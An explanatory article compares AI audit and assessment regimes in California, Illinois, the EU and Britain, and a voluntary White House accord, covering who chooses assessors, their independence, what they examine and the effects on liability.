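An Illinois bill, SB 315, includes the compulsory audits that California dropped. If the two states' requirements turn out to be similar enough, a developer could ask California to accept the same audit under SB 813's rule against duplicate work, and a weak audit in one state could then count in both.

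At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can sue to enforce it. Mondaq describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

The accord could still be useful. A board committee that receives an auditor's report can't easily claim later that nobody warned it. A company that advertised an audit it hadn't had could also be sued for misleading the public. But the companies can choose their own auditors and agree with them on what to examine. Nvidia has signed the accord, making it the only one of these American schemes to include a leading chip designer, but an audit of Nvidia's internal controls might not cover its chips.

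### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside many of them. For high-risk systems, it uses notified bodies, which are laboratories or certification companies that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. These bodies must meet legal requirements on competence, independence and cybersecurity.

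Many high-risk AI systems don't need to be assessed by a notified body. A company that sells AI for screening job applicants can assess its own system and declare that it complies. Some biometric systems need a notified body if the company hasn't fully applied official standards. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirement depends on the law covering that product. An AI hospital assistant that only transcribes consultations might not count as a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses probably would, and would usually need a notified body.

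Where a notified body is involved, it has the right to examine the training data and, if other checks aren't enough, the trained model. California's auditors lack these rights. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning, so the assessment can cover them. However, the firm that sells the assistant may rent its model from another company and have no training data to hand over.

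The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Their developers have had to assess and reduce serious risks since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the rules began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they bring in qualified, independent evaluators as well as running their own tests.

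The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more of them. Developers also choose the evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

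The Commission has the stronger option of evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, which means it chooses the assessor. It would probably use this power only when it suspected a problem, so most evaluators will still depend on the developer for work.

A new European liability directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. The directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. An assessor's finding of such a breach could therefore help an injured patient win a claim. It wouldn't help the hospital recover its own business losses, which the directive doesn't cover.

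### Britain's plan for assurance professionals

Britain has no law that requires outside audits of advanced AI. In September 2025 the government published a plan to improve the market for third-party AI assurance, the British term for this kind of assessment. The government proposed a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and work out what information companies should give assessors. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assessment methods.

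The plan leans towards certifying individual professionals over time instead of accrediting firms straight away. That makes some sense while test methods are immature, because a certificate can show that someone handles evidence properly even if the tools keep changing. But a certified professional can still work for a firm that badly needs to keep its largest client. And because hiring these professionals is voluntary, the plan may mostly improve audits of companies that already wanted good ones.

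Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Such a statement doesn't settle who would accredit the evaluators or whether countries would accept each other's results.

### What the rules leave out

| | California's current laws | California's proposal | EU high-risk rules | EU code for models | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
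| Hardware | Only controls that state law requires | No separate assessment | No separate assessment | No outside chip tests | Left to company and auditor |
| Models | Only controls that state law requires | Large developers' models | Only as part of a high-risk system | Most capable models | Left to company and auditor |
| Deployment | Only controls that state law requires | Deployment by large developers | Yes, but often self-assessed | Developer's release, not each customer's system | Left to company and auditor |
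| Assessor competence | Little checking for the register; IVO criteria due in May 2027 | State licence | Designation by a national authority | Must be qualified | No common test |
| Independence | Conflict rules, but client can choose and pay | State might assign assessors | Conflict rules, but client chooses | Must be independent, but developer chooses | No common rule |
| Publication | Report goes to the client | Full findings go to the state | Certificate, not the full report | Reports go to regulators; some summaries published | No common rule |
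| Effect on liability | IVO-standard audit relevant in court | Not settled | Breaking safety rules can point to a defect | No immunity | None directly |

Britain's plan would mainly add to the row on assessor competence. New York's law adds to none of the rows, because it requires no outside audit.

Under these schemes, outside assessors don't routinely visit foundries to look for altered masks or server makers to review firmware. Nor do the schemes require visits to the contractors who supply training data. They also don't cover the volunteers who maintain popular packages or most of the tools in a release pipeline. An attack like the one on LiteLLM, which began with a security scanner, could therefore happen again at a company that no AI audit law covers.

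Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will fill part of this gap. From 11 December 2027, it will require makers of most connected hardware and commercial software to meet security standards and fix vulnerabilities. Some products, such as firewalls and tamper-resistant processors, will need an outside assessment, but makers of most ordinary software can assess themselves. The Act largely exempts free software that nobody sells, so the company that builds such a package into a product will be responsible for its security. For the hospital's assistant, that company is the application firm, which has customers it could lose and can pay someone to check the code.
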